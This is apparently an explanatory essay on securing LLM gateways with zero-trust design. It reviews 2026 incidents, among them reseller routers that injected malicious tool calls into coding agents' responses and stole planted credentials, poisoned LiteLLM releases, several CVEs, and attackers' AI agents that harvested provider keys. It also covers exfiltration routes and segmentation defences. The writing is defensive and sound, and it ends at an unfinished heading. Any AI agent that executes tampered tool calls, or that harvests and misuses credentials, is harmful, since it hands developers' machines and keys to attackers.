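# Zero-trust design for LLM gateways: segmentation, identities bound to keys, and safe operation when checks fail

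## What is an LLM gateway, and what does zero trust ask of it?

An LLM gateway is a proxy server between applications and large language models. Applications send their requests to the gateway instead of directly to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The gateway checks who is calling, picks a provider, adds the provider's secret key, forwards the request, returns the answer and records what the call cost. Vendors and researchers also call it an AI gateway or an LLM router.

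Zero trust is a design rule from network security. It requires a system to authenticate and authorise each access, regardless of where the request comes from on the network or whether it passed an earlier check. An LLM gateway is an obvious place to carry out these checks. However, the rule also gives no reason to trust the gateway itself, which reads every prompt and holds every provider key.

Organisations accept that concentration because it is convenient. According to the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a gateway keeps the provider key on a server, shows administrators which developer or team used what, applies budgets and rate limits to everyone, and records every model request in an audit log. A company can also change provider without changing anything on its developers' machines, and when someone leaves it revokes one credential. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway,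 does much of this with "virtual keys", each with its own permitted models, budget and rate limits. InfoQ (2026) describes a version of Anthropic's own product, the Claude apps gateway, for Amazon's cloud. It caps daily, weekly and monthly spending for an organisation, a group or a single user, and it can switch to another cloud region or account when one fails.

The drawback is that a gateway is one more piece of infrastructure to run and keep up to date. New releases of Claude Code add capabilities, and the corresponding features break if the gateway does not forward them.

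### One request, there and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on their laptop to fix a failing test. The agent sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may use. The model answers with tool calls, which are structured instructions for the agent to execute, such as a shell command or a package installation. The agent executes them, sends back the results, and repeats. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that tool calls run with the developer's own authority. The requests that leave the laptop contain the system prompt, the tool definitions, parts of the code repository and the output of earlier commands, including any passwords in that code or output.

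Connecting the agent to a gateway takes two settings, an address and a token, which Anthropic's example sets with two lines in a shell. The token is typically a bearer token, which, like an ordinary API key, works for anyone who holds it. It authenticates the developer only to the gateway.

The agent then opens a connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. That connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider. Between the two, the prompt, the answer and every tool input and output exist as readable text in the gateway's memory. This is normal for any proxy that ends TLS. Encryption can also end before the gateway. In the production set-ups that Anthropic describes for its gateway, a load balancer or similar front end receives the encrypted connection and passes requests to the gateway processes over plain HTTP. Unless the platform encrypts that hop by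 other means, the prompt is readable on both machines and on the internal network between them.

Gateways differ in how they process a request. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* describes one sequence. The gateway looks up the caller's virtual key in a cache, or in its database if the cache has no entry, and checks the key's budget. It then counts the request against per-minute limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. A router then spreads the load across deployments of the chosen model.

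The gateway can also run guardrails around these steps. These are filters, often models themselves, that screen prompts or answers. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* lets administrators place one before the model call, alongside it, after it, or on the logged text. A guardrail that runs alongside the call saves time, because the gateway only has to hold back the answer until the filter finishes. By then the provider already has the prompt, so the filter can block a bad answer but can't keep a password in the prompt from leaking. A guardrail on the logs can't block anything. Administrators can also set many guardrails to skip tool results, which in a coding agent's traffic include file contents and command output. Several of the filters in LiteLLM's examples are other companies' services, each with its own address and key, so using one gives another company access to the text.

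Any of these checks can break. A gateway fails open if it lets a request through when a check cannot run, and fails closed if it refuses the request. One gateway may do both. Anthropic's gateway will not start if it cannot reach its database or the company's sign-in service, but if the database goes down later, it keeps serving requests without enforcing spending limits, unless an administrator has chosen otherwise. LiteLLM's connector for PromptGuard, a guardrail product, blocks requests by default when PromptGuard returns an error.

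Once the request has passed the checks, the gateway attaches the provider's key. In the setup Anthropic describes, all forwarded traffic shares one provider credential, so the provider cannot tell developers apart from the credential alone. The gateway may also rewrite the request, because providers expect different formats. If a request contains an image link and the provider does not accept links, LiteLLM downloads the image itself, so the gateway makes outbound connections to addresses its callers supply. Because gateways routinely change what clients send, tampering is harder to define and to detect.

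If the provider's service fails, LiteLLM retries on another deployment of the same model and then falls back to the next group of models in its configuration. A fallback can send the prompt to a different company, which may have different rules about keeping data.

The answer streams back through the same two connections and, like the request, is readable in the gateway. Guardrails set to run after the call inspect it, then the agent receives it and runs any tool calls it contains. Xie and colleagues note that the agent cannot tell from outside whether it got the provider's exact response or a substitute. Logging comes last, and LiteLLM records spending and updates its counters in background tasks after the client has its answer, so that database writes don't slow the request. The audit trail is therefore the gateway's own record of what it did. The provider's bill is an independent check,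 but only on the total for the shared key.

### The tenets of zero trust

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard reference on zero trust. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions on each request, with no more privilege than the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". The older approach put a firewall at the network's edge and gave anyone who had logged in broad access to what was inside. An attacker who got past the edge could move freely between machines.

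Rose and colleagues use an airport to illustrate what they call an implicit trust zone. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and crew near the gates, where everyone is trusted equally. The checkpoint cannot apply any rule past its own location, so the remedy is to shrink the zone and move the checks closer to whatever needs protecting.

The idea of zero trust predates the term. Spencer and Pizio (2023) recount in *The de-perimeterisation of information security* that the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, argued for "de-perimeterisation." The group's commandments (Jericho Forum, 2007) include "Assume context at your peril." John Kindervag coined "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester, and Google built a large working version called BeyondCorp. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) presented it as doing away with the privileged company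 intranet.

Rose and colleagues divide access checks between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which evaluates the evidence and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends commands to the enforcement point and may issue a credential for the session. In their ideal model, these components communicate over a control channel separate from the one that carries application data. In LiteLLM, by contrast, the same server looks up the key, applies the budget, forwards the prompt and holds the provider credential.

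The publication describes its seven tenets as an ideal goal and notes that a given strategy may not implement all of them in their purest form. Each tenet appears below with what it implies for an LLM gateway.

| Tenet, in brief | What it implies for an LLM gateway |
|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service is a resource | Models, provider keys, prompt logs, caches and guardrail services each need an access rule of their own |
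| Secure all communication, wherever it runs | Encrypt and authenticate the internal hops too, including load balancer to gateway and gateway to database |
| Grant access per session, with least privilege | A token for one model opens neither the other models nor the administration pages |
| Let dynamic policy decide, using identity, software, device and behaviour | Weigh which program is calling and from what machine, as well as which developer |
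| Monitor the integrity of all assets | Check the gateway's own code, dependencies and configuration |
| Authenticate and authorise strictly before access, and keep re-checking | Use short-lived credentials and re-check during long agent sessions |
| Collect information and use it to improve security | Log calls and decisions, and guard the logs, since they may hold prompts |

Existing products meet some of these requirements. With Anthropic's gateway, developers sign in through their company account and receive a bearer token that lasts an hour by default. The gateway maps company groups to permitted models and rejects requests for any others. If the company disables an account, the next token renewal fails. These controls meet the demands for least privilege and repeated checks reasonably well. LiteLLM's cached key lookup is a milder case of reusing an earlier verdict, which Rose and colleagues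 allow by accepting that the evaluation may have happened "sometime recently".

The fourth tenet is only weakly met. Anthropic warns that its gateway's token identifies the developer who approved the sign-in, not the program using it, and that any client can fill in the request fields that name the software. The gateway also has no sign-in for unattended build jobs, so Anthropic advises connecting them directly to the provider, which means the gateway can't monitor them at all.

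A wider problem is that clients can bypass the gateway. In one of NIST's deployment models, the enforcement point sits directly in front of a resource, which communicates only with that enforcement point. An LLM gateway lacks this exclusive position because the provider's service accepts requests from anyone with a valid key. Anthropic says that a developer with their own credential can go around the gateway. Preventing this requires tight control of the keys and network rules that block other traffic to the provider. As an enforcement point, the gateway therefore depends on outside controls, including the kind of network barrier that zero trust was supposed to make less important.

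Zero trust guidance for AI has mostly added to the list of things to protect. In 2020, Rose and colleagues briefly discussed software agents that manage security. They called authenticating these agents an open issue and warned that an agent might need only an API key where a person would need a second login factor. They also foresaw that an attacker could trick an agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft announced a "Zero Trust for AI" strategy at the 2026 RSA security conference, and followed it with assessment checks for AI, guidance on AI memory and an e-book on securing agents (Microsoft, 2026). The AI part of its zero trust workshop covers visibility into AI use, identity and access, data in prompts and outputs, the environments in which agents are built and run, and the flow of AI signals to security staff. Microsoft bases its zero trust assessment tests partly on material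 from NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It assumes that existing zero trust principles also apply to AI. That seems right for prompts and outputs treated as data, and a gateway is a sensible place to apply the rules. But designers still face the older question of what happens when an attacker controls the component that applies them.

### An enforcement point that nobody should trust

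Rose and colleagues warn that because every connection needs the decision components' approval, a compromised policy administrator could allow access to resources that policy would have denied. A staff member with access to the rules could also change them or make a mistake. Their remedies are careful configuration, monitoring, and logging every change for audit. These are sensible, but they work mostly after the fact, and they need a log that an intruder can't edit. A gateway that writes its own records can't easily provide one.

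The closest precedent for an LLM gateway is the access proxy through which Google employees reached internal web applications, described in *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016). Like an LLM gateway, it terminated the TLS connection, identified the caller, applied company rules and logged the request. It also removed the user's credential before forwarding the request, so that the application could not replay the credential. The proxy and the application authenticated each other cryptographically, so the application could rely on the user and device information the proxy sent. Google kept the proxy's rules coarse and left finer decisions, such as who may edit a particular record, to the application.

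An LLM gateway lacks part of that arrangement because the application behind it belongs to another company and sees only one shared key, so it cannot run a second check on which developer may do what. Whoever controls the gateway can read everyone's traffic, send requests on their behalf and spend their money. The return traffic is also more dangerous, because a coding agent executes part of it. Xie and colleagues describe four classes of attack by a malicious gateway, including rewritten tool calls and copied credentials, and attribute all four to the gateway's ability to read the traffic.

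Anthropic's gateway can also push settings to developers' machines, including hooks that run shell commands. To guard against impostors, Claude Code won't sign in to a gateway with a public internet address unless the company has declared that address block as its own internal network. It also stores the gateway's certificate from the first connection and compares it at later sign-ins, session renewals and settings downloads, but not on model requests.

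The address rule is largely compatible with zero trust because it is used alongside a certificate check. Rose and colleagues allow network location as one piece of evidence among several, and object only when location alone is enough. Neither check stops an intruder who takes over the genuine gateway, because the intruder then has the right address and the right certificate.

A login page alone therefore does not satisfy the tenets. They also require limits on what each part of the gateway can reach, and they require callers to prove their identity with something harder to copy than a string of characters. The client also needs a reason to trust the gateway, and hardware-isolated enclaves are one proposed way to provide it. Someone must also decide in advance what the gateway may still do when a check is unavailable.

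### Who runs the gateway

How much of this is achievable depends on who operates the machine.

An organisation that runs its own gateway chooses the code, holds the keys and can inspect the logs. The threats come from intruders, careless or hostile administrators, and developers of the software the gateway depends on. The organisation can impose all seven tenets, even if some are expensive.

A supplier's gateway is a service from a named company. LLM Gateway's *Claude Code Integration* shows that a developer only has to change the address that Claude Code uses, and the requests then appear in the supplier's dashboard. In the company's recorded example, a DeepSeek model does the coding. The customer cannot see the machine that reads its prompts, but it can ask about the supplier's security controls, its supply chain and the cost of leaving, and write the answers into a contract. Rose and colleagues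 recommend weighing these factors for any service provider. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, does not endorse, maintain or audit other companies' gateways, so the customer should not expect it to have done this work.

Some gateways are run by unknown resellers, who offer access to models at a web address with no accountable company behind it. Ready-made software makes such a service easier to start. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that one popular template, New API, has 25,400 stars and 1.25 million downloads, though those figures include many people who run it for themselves. Researchers have tested resellers' routers and found that some tampered with tool calls.

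Rose and colleagues limit their tenets to work inside an organisation or with its partners, reasoning that nobody can impose internal policy on outsiders. By the same reasoning, a reseller's customer can enforce almost none of them. Xie and colleagues' threat model assumes that this sort of operator has full control of the host and wants to misuse it. They observe that a client cannot tell an honest operator from a dishonest one unless the operator proves what code it runs. Without that proof, the customer controls only what the agent sends and which tool calls it runs without asking for approval. Developers who let the agent run every tool call without approval give up that second control, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that router attacks work best in that setting.

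## How have LLM gateways been attacked?

An attacker can control an LLM gateway by operating it, tampering with its software package, or breaking into one that someone else runs. All three happened in 2026. The public evidence about dishonest operators comes mostly from one measurement study, and most of the remaining evidence concerns LiteLLM. According to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz, LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments. Its long list of flaws is not evidence that other gateways are safer, because outside researchers can read LiteLLM's code but not the code of closed gateways.

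### Dishonest operators

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) carried out the main field study of resellers' routers, *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), they then tested whether each router tampered with the tool calls in its answers, and planted secrets in their own requests to see whether anyone would use them.

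The study checked routers for payload injection, in which the router puts malicious code into the answer returned to the agent, and secret exfiltration, in which it copies credentials out of the traffic. To detect exfiltration, the researchers planted two kinds of secret that an honest router has no reason to use: "canary" credentials for Amazon's cloud, AWS, which they owned and could monitor, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

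Nine of the 428 routers (one paid, eight free) injected malicious code. Two used triggers to evade detection. Seventeen touched the planted AWS credentials, and one took ether, a cryptocurrency, from the researchers' wallet. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* adds the last two figures together and reports 18 routers that abused credentials.

About 2% of the routers injected code and about 4% misused a secret. Even these rates matter because a coding agent sends many requests through the same router, and a single altered shell command can be enough to take over the developer's machine.

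An honest router operator can also put its customers at risk, because it may buy access from another router. Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that a client configures only the first step of that chain. Liu and colleagues studied this risk in two further experiments. In one, they leaked an OpenAI key. Whoever picked it up used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) with GPT-5.4 and to run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

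In the other experiment, the researchers put weakly configured decoys online. These handled 2 billion billed tokens, and 99 credentials passed through them in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was already running in "YOLO mode", with nobody approving its tool calls. This is the most worrying result in the study, but these users had connected to a badly secured service and may be more careless than most.

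The sample was limited to routers that shoppers could find in April 2026, because nobody has a complete list. One of the 28 paid routers was an offender, so the true rate among similar sellers could plausibly be anywhere from well below 1% to about 18%. That range is too wide to show whether paying makes a customer safer. The study also counts routers rather than traffic, so a router with ten users has the same weight as one with ten thousand.

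The counts are probably also too low, because they would have missed a router that waits for a trigger the researchers never hit, or one that copied the planted credentials without using them. Injected code can also be hard to spot. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tests four levels of subtlety, from replacing the whole answer to adding text that a language model has rewritten to resemble normal output. Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that clients can run themselves.

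### Poisoned packages

An organisation that runs its own gateway avoids these operators but still installs code that others publish. On 24 March 2026, a group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index for Python packages.

TeamPCP was able to publish under LiteLLM's name because it had already compromised Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system used. The group used Trivy to obtain the maintainer's PyPI credentials, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

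The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when the LiteLLM proxy started. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The second version therefore also endangered laptops and build servers that had the package installed but ran no gateway.

Trend Micro found that the malware searched for more than 50 categories of secrets, including cloud credentials, the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to servers, and secrets stored in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The malware also carried tools for spreading through Kubernetes and installed a backdoor so that the attackers could return. SiliconANGLE lists API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft Azure among the targets.

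A bug in the malware in version 1.82.8 made it keep starting new copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose researchers then found the compromise, according to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026). The attackers also tried to slow the response. Proulx (2026) reports that they used a maintainer's account to silence the disclosure, deface repositories and expose 70 private ones.

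Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while Snyk gives about three hours. Snyk also reports roughly 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day. At that rate, users would have downloaded LiteLLM about 94,000 times in 40 minutes, or 425,000 times in three hours. Both figures are upper limits on downloads of the malicious versions, because many installations are pinned to an older release.

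LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Less than seven months later, attackers published another malicious release through the company's own pipeline.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second compromise to a mistake in May. A configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories contained the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. The company noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub did not ask for a second login factor when the intruder used the token, because the owner had already supplied one when creating it.

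The intruder then collected tokens from two engineers and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI model services. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to release bug fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The intruder used one stolen token for each role. Jensen and Wang note that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but that would have left more noticeable traces in the logs.

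A compromised version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI and in LiteLLM's container registries at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM froze the PyPI release at 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that the malware stole cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI provider keys. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

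LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. A valid signature shows that a release came from the expected pipeline, but not whether an intruder was using that pipeline. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key and adopted "keyless" signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the system that made the release. This removes a key that an intruder could steal, but it would not by itself have stopped the October attack, because the intruder used the real pipeline.

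### Flaws and weak settings in self-run gateways

Attackers don't need such elaborate methods for many gateways, because their owners have left them open. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM installations on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no authentication. LiteLLM used to give every caller administrator access if the operator had not set up authentication, but it has since changed that default. The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, and some of the open installations may be abandoned tests or other researchers' decoys.

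Shriki's report also describes two vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, the security industry's identifiers for publicly known flaws. CVE-2026-59822 affected LiteLLM's support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The MCP connection accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens intended for an outside service such as GitHub. When a token failed LiteLLM's check, the code treated it as an outside service's token and let the caller in with an empty identity. Anyone with a made-up token could therefore use any tools that the organisation had opened to all users, which might include searching a database or reading a code repository.

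The other vulnerability, CVE-2026-59821, was in LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which filter dangerous text. Administrators could write a guardrail as Python code, and the gateway would run it. An attacker with administrator access could use this feature to run any code with full control of the host. On the 9.6% of installations that Wiz found open, anyone could get that access.

Guardrails had already caused a leak in March without any attacker. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM wrote the caller's API key in plain text to its spending logs and monitoring data, where anyone with access could see it.

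Another flaw, CVE-2026-42208, was in the code that checks callers' keys. According to NixOS, someone with no account could read the gateway's database, and possibly change it, by sending a specially written key. The database gave access to the credentials the gateway managed.

CVE-2026-84377 weakened the separation between developers' virtual keys and the provider's real key. Any authenticated user could redirect an outgoing request to an address of their choice, and the gateway would send the provider's key with it. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", partly because the attacker needs an account. But a company gateway may give every developer an account, so an attacker with one stolen virtual key could have obtained the company's provider keys.

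Attackers have exploited some of these weaknesses. CVE-2026-59822 is in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, and Wiz also saw attackers exploit it on its own decoys. NixOS's record for CVE-2026-42208 links to the same catalogue.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes what Microsoft saw intruders do inside LiteLLM gateways. The attackers' program read the gateway's environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. It picked out provider keys, the LiteLLM master key, database connection details and the login for the administration pages. It then tried several ways of sending these out, in case a missing tool or a network rule blocked one. Some attackers also mined cryptocurrency or arranged to keep their access.

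In June, the security company Darktrace observed another attack in which the visible result was also cryptomining. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* reports that the server ran LiteLLM and had permission to use Amazon's model service, Bedrock, and that its owner had left remote login open to the entire internet. Such a server also has access to a company's prompts, which a more patient intruder might have collected without drawing attention.

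Attackers have partly automated the search for gateways. In November 2026, Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported on attackers who ran AI agents with ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes how the agents looked for LiteLLM, One API, New API and similar tools, took the provider keys stored in them, tested the keys and pooled those that worked. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

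The attackers used mostly ordinary methods, looking for default passwords, management pages with no login and half-finished installations that anyone could claim. They graded a lead as level 1, a working key as level 2, and readable data or a balance they could spend as level 3. They saw little value in keys that had been public for more than 30 days, so an owner who discovers a leak after a month is probably too late.

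Amazon learned all this from its decoy servers, some of which posed as services offering access to language models from 3 October to 5 November. The attackers' agents made the same mistake as the Codex users in Liu and colleagues' experiment: they used the decoys as their model provider and sent them their instructions, tool histories and findings. Those records described work against "hundreds of targets", but they are the agents' own notes, and Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that little is known about the effect on victims.

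### Which flaws have fixes

Dholakia and Jaffer confirm in *Security Update* that LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-42208 in version 1.83.7. It fixed the MCP flaw in 1.84.0, and the flaw that sent out provider keys in 1.88.6, 1.96.2 and several other release lines. On 1 December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) listed no evidence that anyone had exploited that last flaw. Shriki reports that a patch is available for the custom guardrail flaw. LiteLLM has not changed a related feature that forwards requests to any address an administrator enters, because it does not consider this a vulnerability. Shriki warns that an intruder with administrator access can still use the feature to steal cloud credentials.

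Partial upgrades can leave a gateway exposed. In June, Obsidian Security published a chain of three flaws in LiteLLM that let an ordinary user take full control of the server and all its keys. LiteLLM had fixed the chain in version 1.83.14, but organisations that had upgraded only to versions 1.83.7 through 1.83.13, to fix a different problem, were still vulnerable, according to Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* (2026).

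Torres (2026) notes in *3 flaws exploited* that the company VulnCheck lists three more LiteLLM flaws as exploited, though CISA does not. On 6 December, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) recorded another flaw, which lets a caller read files without logging in. VulnCheck gives it the maximum severity of 10. Fixes are available in 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5, and OffSeq knows of no attacks. By mid-November, nobody had named a fixed version for the login bypass that ARTEX agents used against One API and related software. Resellers also use this software, so even an honest reseller may be running a router that outsiders can get into.

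Upgrading a gateway doesn't invalidate stolen keys. Digital Matters advises anyone whose gateway was ever reachable from the internet with weak settings to replace the provider keys behind it.

The table sets out what each attack or flaw took for granted.

| Incident or flaw | Implicit trust it exploited | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers' routers, April 2026 | A router returns the provider's answer unchanged and leaves secrets alone | Developers' machines, cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency wallet |
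| Liu and colleagues' decoys | A service that answers like a model provider is safe to use | 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | A security scanner may run near publishing credentials, and a package under LiteLLM's name is genuine | Cloud, Kubernetes, SSH and AI provider credentials |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | A token that passed a login check once is still in the right hands, and a signed release is safe | Cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI provider keys |
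| Default keys and custom guardrail code | Anyone with the master key is an administrator, and an administrator's code is safe to run | Full control of the gateway's host |
| MCP login bypass, CVE-2026-59822 | A token that LiteLLM doesn't recognise must belong to another service | Tools and data connected to the gateway |
| Database flaw, CVE-2026-42208 | The text of a key is safe to use in a database query | The gateway's database and the credentials it manages |
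| Provider keys sent elsewhere, CVE-2026-84377 | A logged-in user may choose where a request goes | Provider keys |
| Attacks that Microsoft observed, August 2026 | Any code running inside the gateway may read all its secrets | Provider keys, the master key, and database and administrator logins |
| ARTEX agents, October and November 2026 | Nobody will find an unprotected installation | Provider keys, which the attackers tested and pooled |

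## How should a gateway be divided so that one breach stays small?

Several attacks in 2026 did a lot of damage because LiteLLM keeps nearly everything in one program. Shriki notes that LiteLLM runs Python code on every request, can forward traffic to internal addresses and connects to company tools, all from the server that holds the provider keys. An intruder who controls any of that code can read the rest. Segmentation divides the program into parts that can reach one another only through narrow, authenticated connections, so an intruder who takes over one part gets only what that part holds.

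### The parts and their boundaries

The table shows one way to divide a gateway into eight parts. Each part needs its own cryptographic identity so the others can check who is connecting. The network should drop any connection the table does not list.

| Part | What it must hold | Who may connect, and what may cross | What the boundary refuses by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request path | Prompts and answers, while a call lasts | Clients send requests and receive answers | Direct connections to providers or the internet |
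| Policy decision | Rules and budgets | The request path sends the caller's identity and the model's name, and receives a signed yes or no | Prompt text, and outbound traffic except to the usage database and logs |
| Provider-key store | Provider keys | The request path sends approved requests, and a forwarder inside the store passes them to the provider | Any request to read a key, and any outside address except the provider's |
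| Guardrail workers | Filter code | The request path sends text and receives a verdict | Outbound traffic, except to an outside filter service if the worker needs one |
| Tool connectors | One tool's credential each | The request path sends approved tool calls and receives results | Callers with no identity, and any outside address except the tool's |
| Admin interface | The right to change rules and add keys | Administrators send changes after a separate sign-in | Developers' tokens and connections from the public internet |
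| Usage database | Spending records | The forwarder adds entries, and the policy decision reads totals | Prompts, provider keys and connections from clients |
| Logs | Records of calls and decisions | Every part except the guardrail workers adds entries, and auditors read them | Edits and deletions |

The provider-key store needs the most care. If the request path fetches a key and adds it to the outgoing request, anyone who controls the request path can copy the key. In the arrangement above, a small forwarding program instead checks the signed approval, attaches the key and sends the request to the one address that belongs to that key. This would have blocked the LiteLLM flaw that let users redirect a request and the provider's key with it. An intruder in the request path could still use the keys through the forwarder, but could not copy them. The drawback is that a second program reads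 every prompt.

Tool connectors should refuse callers they can't identify, even for tools that seem harmless. Shriki points out that LiteLLM has a setting that opens a tool to every user, which its documentation recommends for internal knowledge bases and calendars. These tools are low-risk only if every caller is an employee, but LiteLLM's MCP login bypass let in outsiders.

*When Every File is an Attack Vector* (Traefik Labs, 2026) argues that a control running inside the program it governs stops working when an attacker takes over that program. It concludes that companies should put the controls for AI agents in a gateway, a product Traefik Labs sells. The same argument for separation applies to a guardrail that runs inside the gateway.

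A gateway can also be split according to which parts may read the text. The design in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) handles readable prompts in an enclave and keeps authentication, quotas and storage outside it.

### Custom code and outbound connections

Filter code needs its own part of the gateway because LiteLLM's custom guardrails could take over the host. It is safer to run the filter in a sandbox, which is a separate process or small virtual machine with few rights, no secrets, no network access, and limits on time and memory. The request path sends text to the sandbox and gets back a verdict. Where possible, that verdict should be a plain yes or no, because a filter that can rewrite answers can also insert a tool call.

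An ordinary software container is not enough to keep a breach small. vLLM, a widely used open-source program that runs language models, has an optional code interpreter that executes model-written code in a container. vLLM's *Security* documentation warns that this container has no network isolation by default, so the code may be able to reach the company's internal systems.

Every part also needs an outbound allowlist, a short list of addresses it may contact. Without one, a caller can use an image link to make the gateway or a model server connect to an internal system. vLLM lets administrators limit such downloads to named domains. The project also suggests turning off redirects, because an allowed site could otherwise redirect the download to a forbidden address. A gateway can go further and give all downloads to a worker that holds no keys.

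The cloud metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, needs more protection than any other internal address. It gives a cloud machine information about itself and can issue temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. The network should block access to it from every part of the gateway that doesn't need it. Filtering the links that callers submit is not enough, because an intruder who runs code inside a part can bypass the filter. A part that does need a cloud identity should get one with very few permissions. For example, a forwarder for Amazon Bedrock needs permission to call models and little else.

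Even with an allowlist, an intruder may be able to send stolen data to an allowed address. If part of the gateway can reach OpenAI, an intruder who controls that part can put the data in prompts, send them with the intruder's own API key, and read them later from that account. The forwarder should therefore remove any provider key that arrives with a request and attach only the company's. The company also has to filter DNS lookups, since an intruder can hide data in them.

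### Model servers behind the gateway

An organisation that runs its own models has a second network to divide, behind the gateway. A large model often runs across several machines that constantly exchange data. The vLLM project warns that this traffic is insecure by default. The traffic relies on PyTorch Distributed, a library that sends messages unencrypted and, for the sake of speed, accepts connections from anywhere without authorisation. One of the library's services listens on all of a machine's network interfaces by default, even if the model runs on only that machine.

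Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how an attacker could take over a server on such a network. In 2024, Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it unpacks. The connection had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could send a message that ran code on the server.

The researchers then found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, though it could link only some of them to working model servers.

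Meta and Modular replaced pickle with safer formats, Nvidia added a check that messages are authentic, and vLLM made a newer engine the default. *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (The Hacker News, November 2025) reported that Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete and that Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more ways to take over SGLang through unauthenticated ZeroMQ messages. SGLang fixed both in version 0.5.10. In July, CERT/CC described another, in an optional backup feature. According to its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), the developers had not responded and no patch was available. CERT/CC advised users to restrict access with network segmentation and to turn off a setting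 that enables pickle, which are the main options for an operator who can't wait for a patch.

The model server needs this network barrier even if it has its own login. vLLM's API key protects only paths that begin with one of four prefixes, such as `/v1`. It does not protect `/invocations`, which gives access to the same models, or `/update_weights`, which can change a model. Anyone who can reach the server directly can therefore bypass the gateway's login, budgets and guardrails. The server should accept connections only from the gateway, and the gateway should forward only the endpoints that callers need.

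Dividing the machines doesn't help much if they share secrets. When vLLM uses Ray, a system for running programs across many machines, it copies nearly all of the main server's environment variables to the worker machines. These may include cloud storage keys and access tokens. Administrators can list variables to leave out, but vLLM treats the whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain.

### Caches that tenants share

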